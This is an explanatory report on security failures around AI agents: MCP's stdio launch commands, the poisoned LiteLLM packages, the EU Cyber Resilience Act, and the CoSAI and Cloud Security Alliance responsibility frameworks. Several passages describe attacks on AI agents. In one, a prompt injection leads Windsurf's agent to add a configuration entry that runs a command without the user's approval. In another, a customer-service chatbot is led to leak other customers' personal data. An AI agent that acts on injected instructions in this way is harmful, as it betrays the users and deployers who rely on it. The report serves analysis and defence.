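Documentation protects only the people who read it, as PocketOS found with Railway's warning about backups. LangChain's maintainers plan to require callers in future versions to state which objects may load. A developer can still choose a dangerous setting, but has to write it in the code, where a colleague reviewing it can see it. Engineers call this a secure default, and it brings the maintainers some complaints about broken applications.

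### The disputed design in MCP

MCP gives models a common way to use tools. A program called an MCP server provides each tool, and the application that uses the tool is the client. Some servers run remotely. Others run on the same machine as the client, which starts them by running a command from its configuration. The two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio).

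OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, criticized how MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building clients and servers, handle that command. The SDKs run any command they are given. The client gets an error if the command doesn't start an MCP server, but only after the command has run. This is harmless when the developer writes the command, but an outsider who can change it can run any program with the application's permissions.

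MCP originally connected a single application to a local process, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the protocol from Anthropic in December 2025. In that setup, the person who configures a server usually runs it on their own computer. Developers have since used the same SDKs to build web platforms, where a stranger may supply the configuration and the platform's server runs the command in it.

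OX describes four ways for an outsider to gain control of the command.

| Route | Example | What went wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| A web platform accepts a command | Letta | The settings page offered only remote servers, but the platform also accepted local ones |
| A filter fails | Flowise | It allowed only certain programs, and one of them could start others |
| The agent edits its own configuration | Windsurf, a code editor | A prompt injection led the agent to add an entry, which ran without the user's approval |
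| A public directory lists a malicious server | Nine of 11 directories tested | They accepted OX's test entry |

OX reports more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. Its list of resulting CVEs has ten entries, though two share a number. OX rates nine of the entries critical and one high. When it published the list, only the entries for LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT had patches. It marked most of the others, including the Windsurf flaw, just as reported.

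The company also claims 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloads are a poor measure of exposure. Automated systems often download the same library every time they build a program, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the SDKs' total at over 400 million a month by July. A program that only launches one fixed command isn't exposed, however often people download it. Press coverage also confused the figures. bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, reported more than 200,000 public servers, while OX had counted about 7,000.

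Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server after reading OX's report, thought the headline made a fairly narrow finding sound broader than it was. The finding was still serious, because OX ran commands on six live platforms. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes OX's researchers as saying these belonged to real companies with paying customers. OX sells software that detects this pattern, so it could benefit from a large estimate, but the six demonstrations don't depend on that estimate.

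### One fix upstream or thousands downstream

OX's best argument is that a single change to the official SDKs would reach every project that updates them, including those whose developers have never heard of the problem. Without it, each team has to discover the danger and write its own protection, which many evidently hadn't done. Passing a stranger's text to a command launcher is careless, but when dozens of projects do it, the launcher probably makes the mistake too easy. OX says that nothing in the SDKs alerted developers to the risk.

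flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists the four remedies that OX proposed:

- Clients could launch only servers described in a manifest, a file prepared in advance, instead of any string of text.
- The SDKs could block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers could have to switch on a setting marked as dangerous before using commands that vary.
- Directories could require a signed security manifest from a verified developer.

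One argument for leaving the SDKs alone is that the feature is meant to launch a program of the developer's choice. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, who builds software for running agents, argued that filtering the command would not stop a malicious server, because the attacker wrote both and could move the harmful code from the command to the server. The reader thought the companies that run the directories should check what they list.

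The argument is convincing for malicious servers but weaker for a platform like Letta, where the attacker may control only the configuration. Even there, it is hard for an SDK to help, because it receives only a piece of text and, unlike the application, can't determine whether a developer or a stranger wrote it.

OX's own evidence also counts against one of its remedies, a list of permitted programs built into the SDKs. Flowise had already restricted commands to a short list of programs, and OX got around the restriction in one step by using an option of a permitted program. A similar restriction in Upsonic, another product on the CVE list, failed in much the same way. OX concludes that filters added by individual projects are inadequate, but a list in the SDKs would have the same weakness if it allowed the same programs, which developers commonly use to start legitimate servers.

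The manifest is a better idea, since users could choose only from complete commands that the developer had approved. It would have stopped the attack on Letta, but would help less with Windsurf if the agent could also edit the manifest. The dangerous-mode setting is the easiest remedy to implement and would at least make developers stop and think. In OX's published sample code, however, the setting accompanies an ordinary command. If every local server needs it, developers will copy it between projects without reading it.

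OX quotes only one word from Anthropic, "expected", and paraphrases the rest. According to OX, Anthropic considers the stdio design a secure default and thinks developers are responsible for checking the input. Anthropic may have given better reasons than OX's summary includes. Anthropic didn't object when OX announced that it would publish.

The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) own *Security Policy* takes a similar position. It states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", that stdio is not a sandbox, and that anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. This covers attacks between a client and a server. In most of OX's cases, however, a third party chooses the command, and the policy's summary of stdio doesn't discuss that situation.

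The maintainers had known about part of the problem for months. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) warned that attackers could spread harmful commands through one-click installation links. The proposal, now final, requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the entire command and get explicit approval. The rule leaves the SDKs unchanged and applies to software on a user's own machine, so it wouldn't have covered a web platform. Delimarsky admits that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, as most of the paid testers did in a later Anthropic study.

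OX considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Windsurf vulnerable, but only Windsurf ran the command without any action by the user. The client's design therefore affected the outcome independently of the SDK. On the evidence so far, the product that let an outsider choose the command could have prevented each attack most directly. The SDK's maintainers aren't blameless, because they could have added a prominent warning, or a second function that accepts only approved commands, at very little cost and without breaking anything. OX's demand for a restriction on all commands is harder to justify.

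### What MCP's maintainers changed afterwards

MCP's maintainers released a large revision on 28 July 2026, three months after OX's report. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists more than twenty changes, none of which restricts launch commands. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the new specification's page on local servers, still has the client launch the server as a subprocess and contains no manifest or list of permitted programs.

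The revision did strengthen authorization, the rules for proving that a client may use a remote server. For example, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post describes a check that stops a client from confusing one login service with another. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. But these rules cover connections over the web, not local servers launched through stdio, so they don't address OX's complaint.

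Compatibility can't be the whole reason the maintainers left the launch command unchanged. The same revision removed the handshake that used to open every connection, which forced developers to rewrite code. The maintainers accepted that disruption so that MCP could run on ordinary web infrastructure. They evidently didn't think restricting commands justified similar disruption, or didn't think it would work.

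In other respects, the revision gives application developers more to do. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a similar view from Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Servers no longer have to store session data, so the client may carry information about a task's progress from one request to the next. An attacker who alters that information could hijack the task unless the developer has programmed the server to check it. Akamai also says the revision removes several older risks.

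The project has a Security Interest Group whose remit includes helping clients "verify what they spawn", isolating local processes, and coordinating security defaults across the SDKs. According to Model Context Protocol's description, the group vets proposals and passes them to the responsible team. A restriction on launch commands, or a safer default, could still come from the group.

### How often the model is part of the flaw

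Most of the flaws above are old kinds of programming mistake in new software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measures how typical this is, using 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components that appear on Huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five security researchers read the records and judged that an attack had to pass through a language model in only 41 cases (1.4%). Another 75 vulnerabilities were in software connected with language models, but an attacker could exploit them without one. The remaining 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. In an earlier collection, the model was a necessary step in 11 of 1,229 cases.

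The share is low partly because of which components the researchers searched, since many AI projects depend on general-purpose software. Their definition is also strict. It would probably exclude CVE-2025-68664, because either a model's output or an ordinary user's data could trigger the flaw, even though Tokarev considers prompt injection the most practical route. Of the MCP cases, it would include Windsurf's but not Letta's.

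The 41 flaws were unusually serious. Just over half were critical, a higher share than among other flaws in language-model software, though Ma, Rong and colleagues put the gap at 15.5 percentage points in one place and 28.8 in another. In 20 of the 41, the application ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written. In seven more it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven the model chose a tool or filled in its inputs. All these attacks require an attacker to influence the model and a programmer to have trusted its output. The model's developer can make it harder to influence, and the application's or framework's developer can treat its output as untrusted.

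Academic research has concentrated on attacks on what the model reads, such as prompt injection. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of agents. About 66% dealt with such attacks, and four papers (4.7%) dealt with misuse of tools, injected code or escapes from a sandbox. These figures don't show which attacks are most common in practice. The review attributes the insecurity of agents to weak isolation between their parts, which lets a problem in one spread to the next. The LangChain flaw fits this description well, since a sentence in a document could lead to a password being extracted from a server.

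Such flaws are difficult to repair, even for specialized software. Ma, Rong and colleagues tested 20 combinations of coding agent and model, including one with GPT-5.2-Codex, on their collection of flaws. The agents repaired flaws that involve a model less often than conventional ones. On average, 72.3% of their patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both.

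## The poisoned LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. Developers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of code libraries. On 24 March 2026, criminals published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component they trust. The attackers wrote the harmful code themselves, unlike the flaws in LangChain and MCP, and companies installed it during routine work.

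### How the attackers gained the right to publish

The attack began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole an access token by exploiting a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's project on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The token still worked three weeks later, and the group used it to tamper with the scanner.

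LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), whose company operated the pipeline, identified three weaknesses in it. The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use. Every step shared one environment, so the scanner could read data meant for other steps. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. The tampered scanner read the credentials, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

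The affected versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and anything stored in environment variables, then sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Users of the company's hosted service or its official container image (a ready-made package of the whole program) were safe, because the image used specific, unchanging versions of its components.

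The attackers' mistake helped expose them. Trend Micro explained that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Claude to confirm what it was, according to Willison's *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026). FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that the project owner's account had closed the public warning on GitHub and that hundreds of bots had flooded the discussion.

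### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM said the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) put the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI runs the index and received its first report only 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. A company that checked its logs for only the 40-minute period could wrongly conclude that it was safe. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious, covering anyone who had installed the library in a window of more than five hours.

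The download counts also differ. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) gives Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over its longer period. One company's automated systems may download a library many times a day, so neither figure is a count of victims.

Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, called Mercor the first organization to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. Lapsus$, another hacking group, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including passports and video interviews. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about that claim.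 The intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. The LiteLLM malware could have stolen it, but the public reports don't establish that it did. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Larger estimates are less certain. The figure in SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) comes from the security company CloudSEK, which also named Nvidia and Samsung as potentially affected. CloudSEK said its figures were a reconstruction of exposure that others still needed to verify.

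### The second attack, in October

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, began signing its container images and moved to short-lived publishing credentials. On 21 October 2026, an attacker used the improved pipeline to publish another malicious version, 1.107.0.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack to May, when the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. Staff removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account. Like the token at PocketOS, this one was far too powerful. It controlled every repository, although the agents needed a token only to propose code changes.

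A release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, to publish fixes faster, the company had let any two engineers approve a release instead. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch off the original rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

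The package was on PyPI for about two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that it was downloaded about 49,000 times and that, within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. As of late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach. The attacker also published malicious container images, so installing from a container image, which had been safe in March, no longer was in October.

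### Which precautions would have worked

The table compares the main precautions against both attacks. The costs are rough judgments.

| Precaution | Who takes it | March | October | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the scanner's exact version | LiteLLM | Would probably have prevented it | No effect | Reviewing each update |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | LiteLLM | Would probably have prevented it, with separate build steps | No effect, because the official pipeline published the release | Rebuilding the release process |
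| Signed releases | LiteLLM signs, deployers check | Could have revealed the direct upload | Little or no help | A check before every installation |
| Locked versions | Deployer | Would have protected existing applications | Same | Regular, tested updates |
| Three-day delay before updating | Deployer | Would have protected | Same | Slower fixes |
| Fewer secrets on each machine | Deployer | Less to steal | Same | Separate accounts and keys |

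Aqua Security could have prevented the March attack by securing Trivy's workflow or revoking the stolen token in time. LiteLLM could have prevented it by keeping its publishing credentials away from the scanner, which did not need them. This was probably the easiest complete protection. Switching to PyPI's short-lived credentials, called Trusted Publishing, was harder because they work only with certain build services. PyPI's list does not include CircleCI, which LiteLLM was using, so LiteLLM had to move its release job to GitHub.

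PyPI responded more slowly than its users needed, but it receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and cannot inspect each one by hand. It automatically quarantines a package when enough trusted reporters flag it. That system handled a related attack on the Telnyx library, but the malicious version still stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes. Holding every new release for inspection would give PyPI more time, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

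As with LangChain, many companies used LiteLLM without choosing it, because an agent framework or MCP server can install it automatically. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not restrict the version in a way that excluded the malicious releases. The frameworks' developers are only partly to blame, because if every library required one exact version of each component, two libraries that required different versions of the same component could not run in the same application. The developer of the finished application can instead prevent unexpected updates with a lock file, which records the exact version and digital fingerprint of every component, including indirect ones. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version.

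A delay of three days would have avoided both attacks, since PyPI removed the packages within hours. But delaying every update leaves known flaws open for longer, which is dangerous when attackers move as fast as they reportedly did with Langflow. PyPI recommends combining the delay with a scanner that identifies urgent security fixes, and two popular update tools already exempt such fixes by default. A delay also works only if someone else finds the malware before it ends. If every user waited three days, no user's machine would crash on the first morning and expose the malware, so detection would depend on the researchers who scan new packages.

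### Why the model is blameless

The malicious code ran as ordinary software on the victim's computer. It required no prompt or tool call, and replacing Claude with GPT would have made no difference. Martin cited Microsoft's finding that the October malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

The deployer might still notice a problem with the agent first. Suppose a thief copies an agent's cloud key and uses it to run AI models at the deployer's expense. The agent begins to fail because the account has reached its spending limit, and the bill looks as if the agent has been calling its model in an endless loop. If the thief also deletes files with the key, the host's log records the deletions under the agent's identity. The calls and deletions are missing from the agent's own trace, which is a good reason to suspect a stolen credential.

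### Fault when a criminal is involved

The thieves intended the harm, so they deserve more blame than anyone who failed to stop them. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026 over alleged membership of TeamPCP. Even if a court convicts them, they are unlikely to be able to compensate thousands of companies.

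Courts sometimes hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a careless act and the harm, but they are less likely to do so when the neglected precaution was meant to prevent that kind of crime. A warehouse company that leaves its doors unlocked can't easily put all the blame on a burglar. A company that exposes its publishing credentials is in a similar position, because those credentials exist to keep impostors from releasing software. LiteLLM's failure to revoke the key is harder to excuse than its unfixed scanner version, because by May the company had already suffered one attack through stolen credentials.

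A company that is the victim of an attack can also be sued over it. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The people whose data it lost had trusted Mercor with their records and had no dealings with LiteLLM or Trivy.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Each party's obligations depend on its role.

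| Role | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a company that makes money from open-source software | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturer | Secure design, security updates, checks on outside components, a list of components | 11 December 2027 |
| Open-source software steward | A documented cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and handling of vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
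| Volunteer who does not monetize the software | None under the Act | |

So in December 2026 the reporting duties apply, but most of the others do not. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the IT company noze, also lists a 14-day period for the final report, which for an exploited vulnerability starts when a fix is available. The European Commission published guidance in July, but it is not binding (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

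A steward is an organization that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. Foundations are the typical example. Rybczynska (2025) notes in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that companies can also be stewards if they do not directly commercialize the project.

LiteLLM is free to download, but a company develops it and sells related services. The Act's introductory text treats software as commercial when its maker uses it as a platform to make money from other services, so LiteLLM's maker probably counts as a manufacturer if it supplies the EU market. If so, it probably had to report the October attack, which came almost six weeks after the reporting duties began. A warning within 24 hours would have helped the authorities but not the first victims, because the attacker was already testing their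 credentials that day.

An unpaid maintainer is in a different position. The Act does not treat accepting donations without a profit motive as commercial, and it excludes people who merely contribute code to a project that is not their responsibility. EU product liability law has a separate exemption for non-commercial open-source software. A volunteer still has some moral duties, such as protecting the publishing account (PyPI already requires a second login factor for publishing), revoking exposed keys and telling users when maintenance stops. But a business that builds a paid product on a volunteer's library can't reasonably expect an overnight emergency response unless it pays for one. Article 13 of the Act similarly requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the components they integrate, including free ones.

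### What a bill of materials can show

A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. On 24 March, a company with a complete, current list for every application could have searched for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and found the affected systems in minutes. noze, which sells tools for producing such lists, argues that they make the 24-hour reporting deadline achievable. That seems right if the list is complete, but the Act requires the list to cover only top-level dependencies. A compliant list could therefore omit LiteLLM if another library had installed it.

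The list would not have identified the malware beforehand, because version 1.82.7 looked like an ordinary new version. LiteLLM's own list might not have revealed the danger from Trivy, since the scanner ran during the build and was not part of the finished library. A component list also does not normally record which passwords the software can read.

Agents add a further difficulty because they can choose tools after the developer has made the list. A coding agent may install a library halfway through a task, or connect to a remote MCP server whose operator can replace its software at any time. The list might name the program that connects to the server but not the code the server runs. To know what the agent used, the deployer needs a run-time record of the name, version and fingerprint of each package it installed and the address of each remote tool it called. For remote tools, even this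 record shows only what the operator chose to disclose about its software. A deployer can reduce the uncertainty by limiting the agent to approved tools and locked packages, but the agent will then be unable to finish some tasks.

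## Shared-responsibility frameworks for agents

When data leaks from a rented server, the cloud company and its customer can blame each other, citing weak security or careless settings. Cloud companies responded to this problem with the shared-responsibility model. In 2026, two industry groups published versions of it for AI agents, which pose a similar problem but usually involve more than two parties.

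### The original cloud bargain

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, splits responsibility for security with its customers. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and basic software, which it calls security "of" the cloud, and customers protect whatever they put there, which it calls security "in" the cloud.

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work differently depending on the product. According to AWS's guidance for system designers, a company that rents a virtual server from AWS must install the operating system's security updates and configure the firewall. If the company uses AWS's storage service instead, AWS runs the operating system, and the company manages only its data, encryption options and permissions. With finished software such as Google Workspace, Google Cloud does most of the security work. For every type of product, the provider is responsible for the underlying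 network and infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for its data and for who can access it.

This worked because each party was mostly responsible for what it controlled. Only AWS can replace a faulty disk in its data center, and only the customer knows which employees should see the payroll. The infrastructure also works in much the same way for every customer, so outside auditors can check it once for all of them. Customers seem to accept the division. In a survey cited in TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025), 95% considered cloud security a joint effort, but 92% also thought providers should help secure customers' workloads, which the model doesn't require.

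Google Cloud openly criticizes the shared-responsibility model. It attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration, which the model usually leaves to the customer, and admits that the two sides' duties during an incident are hard to define. It prefers what it calls shared fate, in which the provider supplies secure starting configurations and stays involved afterwards. That approach would have suited PocketOS. Under a strict reading of the shared-responsibility model, PocketOS was responsible for its token's excessive permissions and for having no outside backup, although Railway's design made both mistakes easy.

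### Five layers and eight roles

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project with contributors from companies including Cisco, Intel, Meta, IBM and Anthropic. Its governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May. The framework divides an AI system into five layers and distributes the work among eight roles.

| Layer | What it covers | Roles |
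|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Company policy, industry regulation, training of staff | AI system users; AI system governance, such as risk officers |
| Information | Data quality, privacy, what an agent may read and keep | Data provider |
| Application | The product built around the model, its tools and its guardrails | Application developer; agent platform or framework provider |
| Platform | Computing power, running the model, the agent's run-time environment | Platform provider; model-serving operator; agent platform or framework provider |
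| Model | Training, testing, documentation of known weaknesses | Model provider |

The orchestration layer falls partly under "application" and partly under "platform", depending on who wrote each part. The deployer is mainly in the top layer, although a business that builds its own agent is also the application developer.

As in cloud computing, duties depend on what the customer buys. CoSAI distinguishes finished AI software such as ChatGPT, platforms such as Amazon Bedrock for building AI applications, platforms such as CrewAI Enterprise for building agents, and rented infrastructure on which the customer runs a model itself. The table shows the customer's duties.

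| Layer | Finished software | AI platform | Agent platform | Rented infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| Model | Not applicable | Customer evaluates the model | Shared | Customer |

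Eleven of the 20 entries are "shared", so this matrix alone wouldn't settle many disputes. The provider's half is worse, because all 20 of its entries are "provider-managed". That includes rented infrastructure, where CoSAI also gives the customer "full accountability", which it defines to mean that the provider offers no default controls. This contradiction looks like a drafting error. CoSAI's appendix is more sensible and leaves the infrastructure company responsible for computing power, storage and networking.

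The framework's central principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, because two companies that both own a check may each assume the other has done it. In CoSAI's terms, the accountable party answers for a task and the responsible party carries it out. Others may support the task or have no part in it. For identity and access management, for example, the platform provider is responsible but the customer's organization is accountable. CoSAI's detailed tables list 17 activities, each with a single accountable party.

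CoSAI applies the principle less consistently elsewhere. Its summary of the evidence each party should keep names two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers. CoSAI could defend this by saying that a layer contains many activities, each with its own owner. Its treatment of tool calls, the point at which an agent does damage, is harder to explain. CoSAI's role descriptions give the agent platform primary responsibility for safety controls around running tools, with the application developer in support. Its table of activities makes the developer accountable for plugins, data connections and application safety systems, with the agent platform only in support. If an agent deletes a database, the platform provider and the developer could each cite CoSAI to argue that the other is responsible.

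### A chatbot that leaks customer data

CoSAI tests its framework on a prompt injection. A business runs a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker's text gets past the guardrails, and the chatbot reveals other people's personal information.

The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating its customers' systems so that an intruder can't move between them. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The business that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may read and planning for incidents.

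This is useful on the morning of the leak because the four companies know what to check and repair. When CoSAI (2026) announced the framework, it said the aim was to replace "whose fault is this?" with the question of which layer's controls failed and who owns the fix. But an injured customer may still need to know whose fault it was. CoSAI doesn't rank the four failures or explain how to divide the loss if several controls failed together.

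The model provider's duty is also ambiguous. Being accountable for a model's susceptibility to prompt injection could mean answering for every successful attack, which is impossible because no developer can yet make a model immune. It could also mean answering only for weaknesses the provider concealed. An honest warning would then fulfill most of the duty, and the application developer would have to deal with the remaining risk. The second reading is more practical, and it would give model providers a reason to publish frank warnings.

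The boundary between the developer and the business is no clearer. Suppose the chatbot needed order records to answer delivery questions, so the business approved its access to the orders table and the developer gave it a credential that could read every row. Both decisions contributed to the leak. In CoSAI's example, the developer is accountable for access controls, but in its table the organization is accountable for access management. The developer could probably have prevented the leak most easily by limiting each query to the logged-in customer.

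CoSAI also assigns accountability for each type of text that reaches the model. The customer, meaning the business that bought the service, is always accountable for text that users type, although it can't control what strangers write. When the customer builds on a platform, CoSAI lists accountability for retrieved documents as "shared". An attacker who can't type into the chatbot directly would probably hide instructions in such a document.

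### How accountability moves with autonomy

CoSAI grades agents from level 0 to level 5, adapting a scale engineers use for self-driving cars. The more an agent does on its own, the more accountability for its behavior passes to the companies that built it.

| Level | The person's part | CoSAI's example | Accountable for the agent's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the work | Search | User or organization |
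| 1 | Starts each action | Code completion | User or organization |
| 2 | Reviews and approves a plan | Document drafting | Application developer |
| 3 | Watches the agent work | Automated testing | Application developer |
| 4 | Handles exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agent platform |
| 5 | Reviews results afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agent platform |

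At levels 4 and 5, the organization that uses the agent is still accountable for setting the agent's limits and deciding when a person must step in. At level 5, CoSAI adds that the organization should require its contract with the agent platform to cover the agent's decisions.

The general direction makes sense, since a person who isn't watching can't stop a bad action. But the two highest levels conflict with the rule of one accountable party. In its announcement, CoSAI describes an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm. The agent platform is responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the application developer for the guardrails on what it may accept, and the firm for the business rules. The agent could accept a ruinous penalty clause because the guardrail checked only the price and the engine had dropped an earlier instruction about penalties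 from a long conversation. The developer and the platform would then both be accountable for the same act.

"Behavior" can be divided into smaller activities with one owner each, as CoSAI might answer, but only after an investigation has found which activities went wrong. Before the incident, neither company could have known which part of the behavior it would have to answer for, so the rule gives the least guidance for the most independent agents.

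The levels also give businesses an incentive to reduce oversight. Organizations classify their own agents, so a business that removes an approval step can raise an agent from level 2 to level 4 and shift some of its accountability to suppliers who had no say in the change. The business must still set limits, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. CoSAI's definition of an agent platform provider also covers software frameworks, so a literal reading would make the maintainer of an open-source library share accountability for an agent that a stranger chose to run unsupervised.

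The scale also doesn't measure how much harm an agent can do. A report that runs every night is at level 4, while a database deletion that a person starts is at level 1. CoSAI suggests that an incident commander should be able to halt an agent within about ten seconds of a safety violation, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

### Harm that arises between components

In SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. They want a responsibility model that specifies who can act, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays. CoSAI addresses the first three in some detail and leaves the question of who pays to others.

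Their objection has some merit because components can each work as designed and still fail together. For instance, the hung commands in Li and colleagues' experiments came from a combination of the model and the orchestration layer, so attributing them to one component alone would be arbitrary.

CoSAI partly anticipates this by making the application developer accountable for integration security. This is reasonable because the developer chose the combination and can test it. However, those tests cover only the parts the developer can access, in the versions available at the time. For example, Anthropic's server bugs in August 2025 could affect applications whose developers had changed nothing.

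Other failures happen because each party assumes the other is handling a task. An application developer may assume that the agent platform passes each user's identity to the database, while the platform's developer assumes that the application filters the results. Once somebody notices the gap, they can add a row to the table assigning the missing duty. Dividing duties by component therefore works well for connections people have already considered, but agents that choose their own tools will keep creating new ones.

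### One owner for the whole agent

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) on 22 June. The model builds on an existing catalogue that divides 247 security objectives among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestration provider, application provider and AI customer. It maps these assignments onto ten layers of an agent, which the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) groups into three domains. The first three layers cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, the next four cover the agent's actions and surroundings, and the last three cover governance.

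The shared-responsibility model also defines an Agent Owner, who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. When an agent hands work to sub-agents, a chain of accountability connects them. The deployer is the natural candidate for Agent Owner because it chose to use the agent and benefits from it.

Making a single owner accountable deals with harm that arises between components better than CoSAI's framework does. If the contract-negotiating agent accepts the penalty clause, the financial firm answers for it, and nobody has to find the faulty part first. An owner that can't pass on the accountability also gains nothing by raising the agent's autonomy level. But the owner also answers for things it can't see or change, such as a supplier's compiler bug. A single owner makes most sense if suppliers still have duties to the owner, so that the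 owner can recover some of the cost from whoever caused the harm.

### What Microsoft, Google and AWS accept

The cloud companies' own documents assign customers most of the responsibility for an agent's conduct. Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI has three layers (platform, application and usage) but no separate layer for agents. Its basic rule is that whoever performs a task is responsible for securing it. Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as Copilot, which leave them with the fewest duties. This advice is sensible for a company with little expertise, and it also helps Microsoft sell Copilot.

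Microsoft calls security a shared responsibility for users of its Agent Framework, a library for building agents, but the framework runs every tool without user approval unless the developer changes the setting. It also sets no limits on the length of text or the rate of requests, because Microsoft can't know what is reasonable for each application. Developers must treat the model's output as untrusted, check the inputs it supplies to tools, and require approval for risky actions. CoSAI, by contrast, describes the agent framework provider as having primary responsibility for the safety of tool calls. Microsoft tells customers who build agents with its Foundry service that they are responsible for complying with all relevant laws and safety standards, even if they start from its sample code.

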